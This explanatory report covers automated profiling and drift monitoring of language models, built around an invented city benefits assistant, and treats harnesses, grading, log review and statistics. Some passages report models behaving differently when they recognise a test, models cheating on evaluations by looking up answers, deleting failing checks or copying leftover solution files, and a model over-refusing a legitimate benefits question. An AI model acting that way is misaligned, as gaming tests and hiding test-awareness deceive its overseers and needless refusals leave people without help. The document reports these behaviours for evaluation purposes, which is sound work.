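# Automated profiling of new language models and detection of use outside the tested domain

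## The two tasks and the words used for them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. To evaluate one, people give it a set of test items and score its answers using a list of correct answers, a program that checks whether code runs, a human reader, or a second model. Companies now release models faster than anyone can examine them by hand, and customers use them for things that nobody tested. Two tasks follow from this. Automated profiling means running the same tests on every new model as it comes out and describing what the model can and cannot do. Monitoring for use outside the tested domain means watching a model in use for signs that conditions differ from those of the tests.

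Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Individual suppliers can also replace their own models quickly. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Fable 5 on June 9. Anyone who started testing Opus 4.7 by hand on its release and took two months finished after both successors were out.

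An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the terms. Suppose a city runs an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit and unemployment benefit. Before launch, city staff tested it on 2,000 typed questions in English, 1,000 on each benefit, and it answered 1,840 (92%) correctly. It now handles 10,000 conversations a day. After launch, Spanish speakers begin to use it, residents discover that they can upload photographs of letters from the benefits office, and the legislature changes the rule on how much a claimant may earn.

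The assistant is an AI system, and the model is one part of it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. The city's system includes its written instructions to the model and a search tool for the city's web pages. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a real counterpart and evaluates the whole running system, including its prompts, the path each language takes through the software, and the people who review failures.

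### What a test result covers

A *baseline evaluation* is a fixed set of tests run the same way on every new model so that the results are comparable. The *harness* is the software that feeds the test items to the model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A *profile* describes a model by several measured abilities or tendencies, each with its uncertainty, whereas a leaderboard gives one overall score. The city's 92% is an overall score. A profile might show 96% on housing benefit and 88% on unemployment benefit, each with a margin of error, and how often the assistant says it does not know.

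A model's score on a benchmark can depend on the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. ARC Prize's recent *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize runs, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

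Astra's score also varied with the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across settings, while in the Provider Adapter harness it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. A buyer who saw only the Provider Adapter scores would conclude that effort hardly matters. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs on Astra point to the same effect.

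The people using a model are also part of the conditions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios, either with help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, with any source they liked. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted this failure. These models are now old, and a current one might do better in the same trial. The result is still a concern for the city's staff, because they typed clear, complete questions and a resident who has just lost a job may not.

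A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is called *evaluation awareness*. This puts at risk what the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, calls "evaluability", the trust that results from before release carry over to the model in use. Beam's developers search its responses for explicit statements that it is being tested, but they concede that a model can be aware without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests this recognition directly. A judge model reads a transcript and answers a probe question about whether it comes from a test or from real use, and the benchmark combines many such answers into an estimated probability. It includes 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment.

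Casper and Mindermann recount that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw so much open evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. This problem probably affects tests of the benefits assistant less than it affects contrived safety scenarios, because a question about rent reads much the same in a test as in use.

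### Inside and outside the tested domain

A system's *tested domain* is the range of tasks, languages, users, tools and conditions covered by its test evidence. For the city, that means English questions about two benefits under the old law, typed by staff. Anything outside that range is *out of domain*. Researchers draw the boundary in several competing ways, but each requires a record of what the testers did. Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to state, among other things, the system's version and environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria.

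A use is out of domain when testing has not covered it, whether or not the training data did. The model behind the assistant was almost certainly trained on a great deal of Spanish text and may answer Spanish questions very well, but the city has no evidence either way. A use can also be in domain but absent from the training data. For example, staff can test the assistant on a form that the city published last week, which cannot have been in the training data. Calling a use out of domain therefore does not mean that the assistant is expected to fail at it.

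*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) is a statistical term, though people often use it to mean "outside the tested conditions". An input is OOD when it is unlikely under a stated reference distribution, so the term has no meaning unless the reference is named. A Spanish question about rent is OOD relative to the city's 2,000 test questions but ordinary relative to the model's training text. An English question about part-time earnings is ordinary relative to the test questions, but it falls outside the tested conditions on the day the new law takes effect, even though its wording is unchanged.

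### Three things that drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, in the model or system, or in what counts as a correct answer. A small formula shows why the list has these entries. Write the share of correct answers as

$$A = \sum_x P(x) \sum_a M(a \mid x)\, C(x,a)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of requests that are request $x$. $M(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the system gives answer $a$ to request $x$, since it can answer the same request differently on different occasions. $C(x,a)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A test estimates $A$ for one mix of requests, one system and one answer key, each of which can change after the test.

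Input drift is a change in $P$. A shop's help desk sees it every January, when customers start asking how to return gifts. In the city's case, it occurs when Spanish speakers start using the assistant and people start sending photographed letters. Suppose Spanish conversations grow to 15% of the total and the assistant gets 70% of them right, while English stays at 92%. Overall accuracy becomes 0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 70%, or 88.7%. The drop of about three points looks mild on a dashboard, even though three in ten Spanish conversations end in a wrong answer.

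A change in the model or system is a change in $M$. The supplier can change a language model without changing its name. During a trial run of *GardenBench* (2026), a small set of tests for daily use, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance dipped slightly between July 26 and July 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests that these changes may have caused the dip, but a slight dip over two days could also be noise. The city can cause the same kind of drift by editing the assistant's instructions.

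The correct answer drifts when $C$ changes. The answer to "Who is the mayor?" changes on the day a new mayor takes office, and a system that still gives the old answer becomes wrong even though the system itself hasn't changed. The new earnings rule makes the benefits assistant wrong in the same way.

Statisticians have older names for part of this. For a classifier that predicts a label $Y$ from an input $X$, DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a software toolkit, splits the joint distribution as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$. In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same; *concept drift* is the reverse. The page adds *label shift*, in which the mix of correct labels changes but the inputs for each label look the same as before. If a factory closes and many more claimants qualify for benefit, the city has something close to label shift, and in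 the formula above this is a change in $P$. The scheme describes only the data, so it does not cover a silent update to the model.

The changes also happen together. A new law brings anxious residents with questions nobody asked before, and the city may rewrite the assistant's instructions the same week.

A drift test compares a whole batch of traffic with reference data. An *OOD detector* scores how unlike the reference data a single input or response is. As DataEval points out, a batch can pass a drift test and still contain a few real anomalies. For example, five photographed letters among 10,000 conversations barely change an average. A *guard model* is a classifier that labels a conversation safe or unsafe, but doesn't measure how familiar it is.

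Three rates describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of real failures that it flags, the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. Suppose 800 of the city's 10,000 daily conversations contain a wrong answer. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 640 of those 800 and 460 of the other 9,200. The staff then have 1,100 conversations to read each day, and the detector's precision is 640 out of 1,100, or 58%.

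### Where the two tasks come from

Profiling draws most heavily on software engineering, where programmers rerun automated tests after every change to catch what it broke. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 2008 the field was coming together around DevOps, which combines developing software with running it, and that MLOps later brought automated monitoring to classical machine learning. *GRAFITE* (2026) applies the practice of repeated testing to language models. People log problems, the platform groups them into issues, and automated runs check each release against those issues. A language model does most of the grading and may be biased, so *GRAFITE* recommends using the results to spot trends and places to look further.

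Concern about systems handling unfamiliar inputs also comes from early writing on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered a system trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$. The system should often perform well on $p^*$ and should detect when it is performing badly. The paper's example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that does very poorly on noisy ones but remains highly confident in its mistakes. The paper also noted that many methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the right answer to each input stays the same, and that this assumption cannot be checked from the inputs alone. This matters for monitoring because failures can go unnoticed. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has since formally linked particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

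The 2016 paper measured distance from the training data. That measure is much less useful for a present-day language model, because the training data include a large part of what people have written and suppliers seldom disclose them in full. A deployer can at least know what it has tested.

### How profiling and monitoring form a loop

The profile records how the system performed, on which kinds of request and in which set-up, and monitoring compares live use with that record. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held asked for this pairing, with a performance baseline first and then a threshold of deviation that triggers a review. When an alarm goes off, people examine the cases behind it and turn what they find into new test items, so the baseline evaluation for the next release is larger.

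In the city's case, a drift test might show that the share of Spanish text has risen from zero to 15%. Staff would then pull a few hundred of those conversations for a bilingual caseworker to mark, which would reveal the 70% figure. The city would temporarily send Spanish speakers to human staff and write 400 Spanish questions. When the supplier released a new model, the city would run all 2,400 questions on it, and Spanish would become part of the tested domain with its own score, whether good or bad.

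The change in the law causes more trouble. Questions about earnings look the same as before, so comparing inputs may not reveal the change. Some of the 2,000 stored reference answers are also now wrong. Until someone who knows the new rule corrects them, a new model that applies the law correctly will score worse than the old model that does not.

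## How a pipeline turns a new release into scores

Suppose the supplier of the city's model releases a successor on a Monday, and the head of the benefits office wants to know by Friday whether to switch. The staff already have their 2,400 questions and reference answers. They still have to make four decisions, each of which can change the score: which version to call, what instructions to give it, how many times to ask each question and who marks the answers.

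Two public documents give advice on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that builds on the NIST draft. The guide is for outside testers who run existing benchmarks, and it mostly leaves out tests of agents, AI systems that use tools over many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, says in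 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will give agents particular attention next.

NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST took comments until March 31, the network cited it in July as an initial public draft, and no final version seems to have come out since. In November, NIST asked for comments on a different draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A city that writes 800-2 into a contract should therefore name the January text.

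| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and access | Notice of a release, a model name, a provider | One fixed version to test | The provider serves a weakened copy |
| Choice of tests | The question the tester wants to answer | Test items with reference answers | Leaked, too easy or faulty items |
| Prompt and settings | Items, instructions, sampling settings | The exact requests | Instructions that suit one model only |
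| Harness and sandbox | Requests, tools, a budget | Answers and a log of actions | Failed tool calls, answers cut short |
| Grading | Answers, reference answers, a marking scheme | A mark for each answer | A biased grader |
| Log checks | Logs of the model and the grader | Marks to keep, correct or drop | Unnoticed refusals and cheating |
| Publication | Marks, settings, logs | A score that others can check | Missing settings |

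### Starting the run and fixing the version

A program can watch a supplier's list of models and start testing when a new name appears, but other pipelines need a person to start them. In *GRAFITE*, IBM's platform for retesting known faults, a user picks the tests and launches the run. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, depends on people submitting models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, anyone who accepts the conditions may submit any model that works with the programme's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. But the programme can't yet serve as a check on every release, because the first of its four phases takes only a few outside models and tasks, and NIST has warned against reading much into the early results.

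The tester then has to specify a fixed version of the model. A supplier may offer a general name that always points to its newest model and a dated name that points to one fixed version. If the city uses the general name for a test that takes two days, it may average answers from two different models without noticing.

A model's scores can also depend on which company runs it. Several providers may host the same model, and the network warns that the copies can differ materially in what they can do. One provider may accept less text at a time than another, or use quantisation, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. Software bugs and wrongly formatted conversations also reduce performance, and are a particular risk when testers host the model themselves.

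As a safeguard, the network advises testers to run a small "exploratory" set of questions and compare the early results with the developer's published scores. Elsewhere, the guide suggests using two to five questions for this set, which is far too few for the comparison. An undamaged model that answers 90% of questions correctly would get all five right 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and a damaged copy that answers 80% correctly would do so 33% of the time. Five questions are enough to detect a model that produces gibberish, but detecting a ten-point drop in accuracy takes hundreds.

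### Choosing questions, and finding the bad ones

The network advises testers to write down what they want to measure before they look for a benchmark, and then to check the benchmark's items by hand where they can. This advice is easy to skip because Inspect, which is AISI's evaluation software, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, both come with many public benchmarks already installed. Testers can run these with little effort and decide afterwards what the results mean.

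Automation also skews testing towards what a program can mark. A short program can check whether the assistant gave the right weekly benefit, but it can't easily check whether a worried claimant would understand the explanation, so a hurried tester scores only the amount.

The network tells testers of the most capable models to avoid *saturated* benchmarks, on which the best models all score so high that the results no longer separate them. That makes sense for ranking models, but the benefits office mainly wants to know whether the new model breaks something that used to work. An easy test is still worth running for this purpose, because a fall from 99% to 93% would point to such a problem.

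Test items can also leak into training data, which testers call contamination, and a model then scores higher than it would on unseen questions. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk, and NIST's new programme uses blind test data for the same reason. Public benchmarks can include canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the files. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language blog's summary of the NIST draft, lists canaries among the recommended precautions. The city's questions are private for now, but they will stay private only if the provider neither keeps them nor trains on them.

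Some reference answers are wrong. In *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says that benchmark builders looking for hard enough questions have turned from undergraduates to doctoral students and then to experts, and that even the experts are sometimes slightly wrong. Models now catch some of the experts' mistakes.

Faulty items do more harm as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the recorded failures. Suppose 48 of the city's 2,400 reference answers are wrong, and both models lose marks for answering those questions correctly. Those 48 questions are a tenth of the old model's recorded failures if the grader fails it on 480 questions, and half of the new model's if the grader fails it on 96.

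Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The researchers were measuring whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results, and a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Almost every agent's predictability score rose once they kept only tasks without known grading errors. They conclude that bad items can distort such measures more than they distort plain accuracy.

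### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

The city's staff have spent a year adjusting their instructions to the old model. They included the instruction to mention the appeal deadline twice because the model often left it out, and they banned a phrase it overused. If the new model gets the same instructions, the comparison will look fair but favor the old model.

The network separates producing answers from marking them. The same grader should always mark every model's answers, using the same marking scheme. Whether every model should also get the same prompt depends on what the tester wants to learn. Identical prompts and settings suit a test of one particular prompt. A tester who wants to know what a model is capable of has to look for conditions that suit it, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of how the model would do with a better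 one.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the choice. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard score is the right one for ranking Astra against its rivals, while the Provider Adapter score better indicates what a customer could get by building around the model. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score would be a mistake.

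The benefits office needs results from runs with both its old instructions and revised ones. It can use the first to predict how the new model will perform if it changes only the model's name in its software, and the second to predict the performance it might get after a few weeks of work.

Revising them on the test questions themselves would spoil the second result. Staff who try thirty versions and keep the best will partly have picked the one that happened to suit those questions. The network calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the items into separate sets:

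- a handful, two to five, for trying things out by hand;
- 70% to 80% for tuning the prompt and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

For the city this would mean about 1,800 questions for tuning and 600 for the result. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so the city could reasonably tune on 400 questions and keep 2,000 for the result. Unlike a one-off tester, the city will reuse the same questions on later releases. If staff study the failures on the final set each time and rewrite the instructions to fix them, that set gradually becomes a second tuning set.

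### Settings and repeated attempts

A language model picks each piece of its answer partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, which should make answers to the same prompt identical, they vary somewhat, as the network notes, partly because providers process requests in batches. The record should also include reasoning effort, because the gain from increasing it differs between subjects.

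Because a model's answers to the same question can vary, testers often ask each question several times. Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. The researchers argue that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, people can route those tasks elsewhere, but they can't plan around an agent that fails on different tasks in each run.

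Several attempts at one item still have to become one number. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the chance that all of them succeed is $p^k$. With $p = 0.7$ and five attempts, the average score is 70%, pass@5 is 99.8%, the chance that most attempts succeed is 84%, and the chance that all five do is 17%. These figures describe one model on one task. A programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep the one that works may care about pass@5. A claimant asks once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the average suits the benefits office better, and the 17% would warn it about people who ask the same thing again and hear something different.

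### The harness, its tools and its budget

For plain questions, the harness just sends each one and stores the reply. The city's assistant also searches the city's web pages. To search, the model writes a request in a set format, and the harness runs the search and passes back the result. If a new model writes its requests in a slightly different format, the harness may not recognise them. The model then answers from memory, without the search results, and its score drops because of a format mismatch that an engineer could fix in ten minutes.

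Length limits cause a similar fault. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it answers, and the grader then marks the unfinished calculation as wrong. A limit chosen for the old model, which wrote less, will penalise the new one.

Testers also limit the total number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, that an agent may use. DCOD cites a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for input and output as an example from the draft. A common budget stops one system from winning simply by using more tokens, but the score then applies only to that budget. Noam Brown, a research vice president at OpenAI, told a symposium in Seoul in July that current evaluation practice was in effect wrong, as the Korean journalist 김 reported in *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 “지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다”…한국에 던진 경고* (2026). Brown wants testers to publish the cost, time and tokens behind a result alongside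 the score, and said that nobody really knows the limits of agents that work for long periods. The argument suits OpenAI, which sells models that improve with more computation, but buyers need those figures anyway, because an assistant that gains two points by taking a minute over each reply may be useless at a help desk.

If a model can run code, testers put it in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting other systems. Inspect and Moonshot supply much of the software for this testing, including the code that queries models, handles errors and records what happened. The network prefers shared software to home-made scripts because it reduces the risk of one-off errors and lets others repeat the work. It also recommends a few small trial runs before the full one. A trial of twenty questions is enough to show, for example, that the model's search tool was never called.

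### Letting a program mark the answers

Exact comparison works when there is one right answer in one form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. A program can mark code by running tests on it. Most of the city's answers are short explanations, which can be worded correctly in many ways, so a second language model has to mark them. That model receives the question, the answer, often a reference answer, and a rubric that describes what an answer needs to pass.

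*GRAFITE*, for example, uses three judge models, each of which scores an answer 0 or 1 and gives a written reason. The test passes if the average is above 0.5, which takes at least two of the three votes. A person can overrule a verdict they find inadequate. In the published demonstration, IBM's researchers tested four of Meta's Llama models on 110 items, and one of the four, Llama 3.3, was also a judge. The researchers acknowledge that judges may favour their own model family, but they set the problem aside because they wanted to demonstrate the platform. That is reasonable, but it makes the scores a poor basis for choosing between Llama and other models.

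The rubric can affect scores as much as the judge does. All four Llama models scored poorly on vague requests, where the rubric expected them to ask for more information first. Llama 4 tended to write unrequested code, while Llama 3.3 explained that it had no live data and suggested where the user could look. The researchers acknowledge that some of these replies might be acceptable, depending on the use. In that case, changing the rubric would raise the score without any change to the model.

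The network therefore wants testers to check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. Suppose the city's automatic judge passes 90% of the new model's 2,400 answers. Caseworkers then mark a random 200 of them and pass 168, whereas the judge passed 180. The judge wrongly passed 15 answers and wrongly failed 3. It agrees with the caseworkers on 91% of the sample, but most of its errors favour the model.

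The sample also allows a correction. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that the network mentions, combines many cheap judgements with a few reliable ones. In its simplest form the corrected score is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

where $J$ is the judge's mark (1 or 0), $H$ is the human mark, $N$ is the number of all answers and $n$ the number in the human-marked sample. For the new model this gives 90% − 6% = 84%.

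If the judge is equally generous to both models, the comparison survives. It may not be. Say the old model scores 86% with the judge and the caseworkers find no net bias there, perhaps because it writes short answers and the judge is fond of long ones. The judge then puts the new model four points ahead, while the corrected scores put it two points behind. The city should draw a sample for each model, and a new one for each release, since a judge that marked the last model fairly may not do the same for the next. (A sample of 200 also leaves some uncertainty in the correction.)

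### What the logs reveal

A model can be marked wrong on a question because it didn't know the answer, refused to give one or stopped partway through, or because a tool failed. The total score doesn't show which of these happened. The network therefore tells testers to keep full logs of the model's and the judge's work and to read some of them, especially those of failures and odd results.

A resident might ask what happens to people who don't report their earnings, and a cautious model might refuse to answer because the question sounds like a plan for fraud. A test of usefulness counts this as a failure because the resident got no help, but the refusal doesn't show that the model doesn't know the rules. A program can search the logs for typical refusal phrases, but "you can't" also appears in good answers about benefits. A language model can better tell refusals from such answers, and the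 network wants its findings checked against human labels too.

Cheating raises scores. Models have looked up benchmark answers online, removed the checks that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. Cutting off internet access prevents some of this, but it also makes the test less like real use if the deployed system has web access, as the city's does.

Once testers find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but passes 15 of those 60 by copying from a leftover file. If the copied answers count as passes, the score is 60%, which includes credit for cheating. If they count as failures, the score is 45%, which is accurate only if the model would have failed all 15 tasks without the file. If the tester drops those tasks, the score is 45 out of 85, or 53%, which is accurate only if the model would have done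 about as well on them as on the rest. It might have done worse, since a model may well look for shortcuts on hard tasks. It is better to delete the file and run the 15 tasks again. If that isn't possible, the report should give all three scores.

Reading the logs can also reveal failures that a total score doesn't. Researchers at Princeton University had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The network also asks testers to report any signs in the logs that a model had identified its task as a test.

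### What to publish, and how long it takes

A score is hard to interpret without the model version, provider, prompt, settings, grader and exact version of the test code. The NIST draft suggests that testers consider publishing results for single items as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. *GRAFITE*'s demonstration shows why item results are useful. Its published overall pass rates are 26.3% for Llama 3.2 and 57.9% for Llama 3.3, but adding up its results by subject over the 110 tests gives about 34% for Llama 3.2 and 48% for Llama 3.3. This shrinks the gap between the two models from 32 points to 14, though the order of the four models tested stays the same. The published totals may count groups of related tests instead of single tests.

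Publishing the full test raises the risk of contamination. According to AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous material such as test questions on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. To limit contamination, the city could similarly publish its methods and a few sample questions and keep the rest private.

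Research groups that test many models in depth do not report within a week. The reliability study behind Princeton University's comment to NIST covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs. It has a dashboard on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public site with results for AI agents. When the researchers submitted the comment at the end of March 2026, their analysis of progress over time ended with models from late 2025.

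The city's narrower question is quicker to answer. Asking 2,400 questions five times each produces 12,000 answers, which takes the new model 80 minutes at 20 seconds an answer and 50 requests at once. If a caseworker needs three minutes to mark an answer, the sample of 200 takes ten hours. Reading 100 suspicious transcripts at five minutes each takes more than eight. Somebody also has to correct the reference answers that the new earnings rule made wrong. France's evaluation institute, in advice that AISI also reports, recommends starting with light tests and testing in more depth only where those find something. Following this advice, the benefits office could have a rough result on Monday evening and spend the rest of the week on the answers that people need to read.

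## From scores to a profile that predicts

By Friday the benefits office has a number. The new model answered 1,800 of the city's 2,000 English questions correctly, which is 90%. Another 2,000 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 90% on 2,000 questions has an interval of plus or minus 1.3 points.

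The head of the office cares most about appeals, because a resident who misses the deadline loses money, but only 40 of the questions deal with them. The model got 36 of those right, which is again 90%, but with a margin of plus or minus 9.3 points. The simple formula behind that margin works badly for small samples with scores near 100%. A standard correction, the Wilson interval, puts the score for appeals between 77% and 96%. To bring the margin down to 3 points, the city would need about 384 questions on appeals alone.

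The more scores a profile contains, the more likely it is that some will be misleading by chance. If the city splits its 2,000 questions into 50 topics of 40 each, and the model is equally good at all of them, two or three of the 50 scores will still probably differ from the model's true accuracy by more than nine points. Staff may then spend time investigating a weakness, in funeral grants for example, that doesn't exist.

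Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions. Suppose the old model got 1,800 right and the new one 1,830, a difference of 1.5 points. The new model was right on 70 questions that the old one missed, and wrong on 40 that the old one got right. If the staff treat the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is 1.8 points, so the improvement could be luck. If they compare the models question by question, the margin falls to 1.0 points, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores alike.

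### These questions, or questions like these

The standard error above assumes that the 2,000 questions represent a larger class, which is often, but not always, what a tester wants. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is the accuracy it would have on all questions of the kind that the test samples.

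An invented example shows how much the margins can differ. Out of 2,000 questions, the model always answers 1,700 correctly, always fails 100, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, so its accuracy is 90%. The table gives the 95% margins, in percentage points, when the staff ask each question once, five times or without limit.

| Attempts per question | Margin for these 2,000 questions | Margin for the wider class |
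|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.7 | ±1.3 |
| 5 | ±0.3 | ±1.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±1.1 |

Repeated attempts average out the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in which questions the staff happened to write. The choice of questions accounts for most of the uncertainty about how the model would do on the wider class. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, states that the usual formula gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy (on the wider class) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the test's own questions). One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a test even when it is uncertain which is better on similar questions.

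The benefits office needs benchmark accuracy to find out whether the new model broke anything that used to work on the stored questions. It also needs at least generalized accuracy to tell the city council how often residents will get a right answer, since residents won't ask the stored questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model*, a kind of regression that other fields have long used. It treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the ability of each language model. In the simplest version, with $p_{mi}$ for the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly,

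$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. Generalized accuracy is then the average of $p$ over the whole distribution of difficulties. It can be well below the chance of success on a typical question. With $\theta = 2.2$, a model has a 90% chance on a question of average difficulty. If difficulties spread widely ($\sigma = 2$), its accuracy over the whole class is only about 80%, because the hard questions cost it more than the easy ones can give back.

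When the regression's assumptions hold, it gives about the same accuracy figures as a plain average, with narrower margins of error. Keller and colleagues showed this with simulated data and with 22 language models on three benchmarks. But the assumptions may not hold. The city's questions might fall into two groups, easy ones about rent and hard ones about part-time earnings, which a single bell curve would describe badly. The method offers some ways to check for this.

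The difficulty estimates are also useful by themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. The writers may have mislabelled the questions, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. NIST also compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables, and judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and their results differed more between questions. An engineer could identify the table questions that models tend to fail and route them elsewhere. This would help less with the logic questions, because more of the failures are scattered.

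None of this applies beyond the class of questions that the test samples. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, notes that people report a score because they expect it to hold for other items, and almost never because they care about the tested items themselves. A mixed model fitted to typed English questions gives no information about how a language model will perform on photographed letters, even if its margins of error are narrow.

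### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is and how it appears in a test. *Item response theory* (IRT), which specialists in educational and psychological testing developed for people, is a theory of this kind that fits in one line:

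$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

$P$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, and $b$ is the item's difficulty. The slope $a$, called discrimination, measures how sharply the item separates test takers with ability above $b$ from those below. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is one half.

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering an easy question ($b = -1$, $a = 1$) correctly and a 27% chance on a hard one ($b = 2$, $a = 1$). If the hard question had a slope of 2, the chance would drop to 12%, because a steeper slope lowers the chance further when a model's ability is below the question's difficulty. A version for multiple-choice tests adds a minimum chance of success, since random guessing produces some correct answers.

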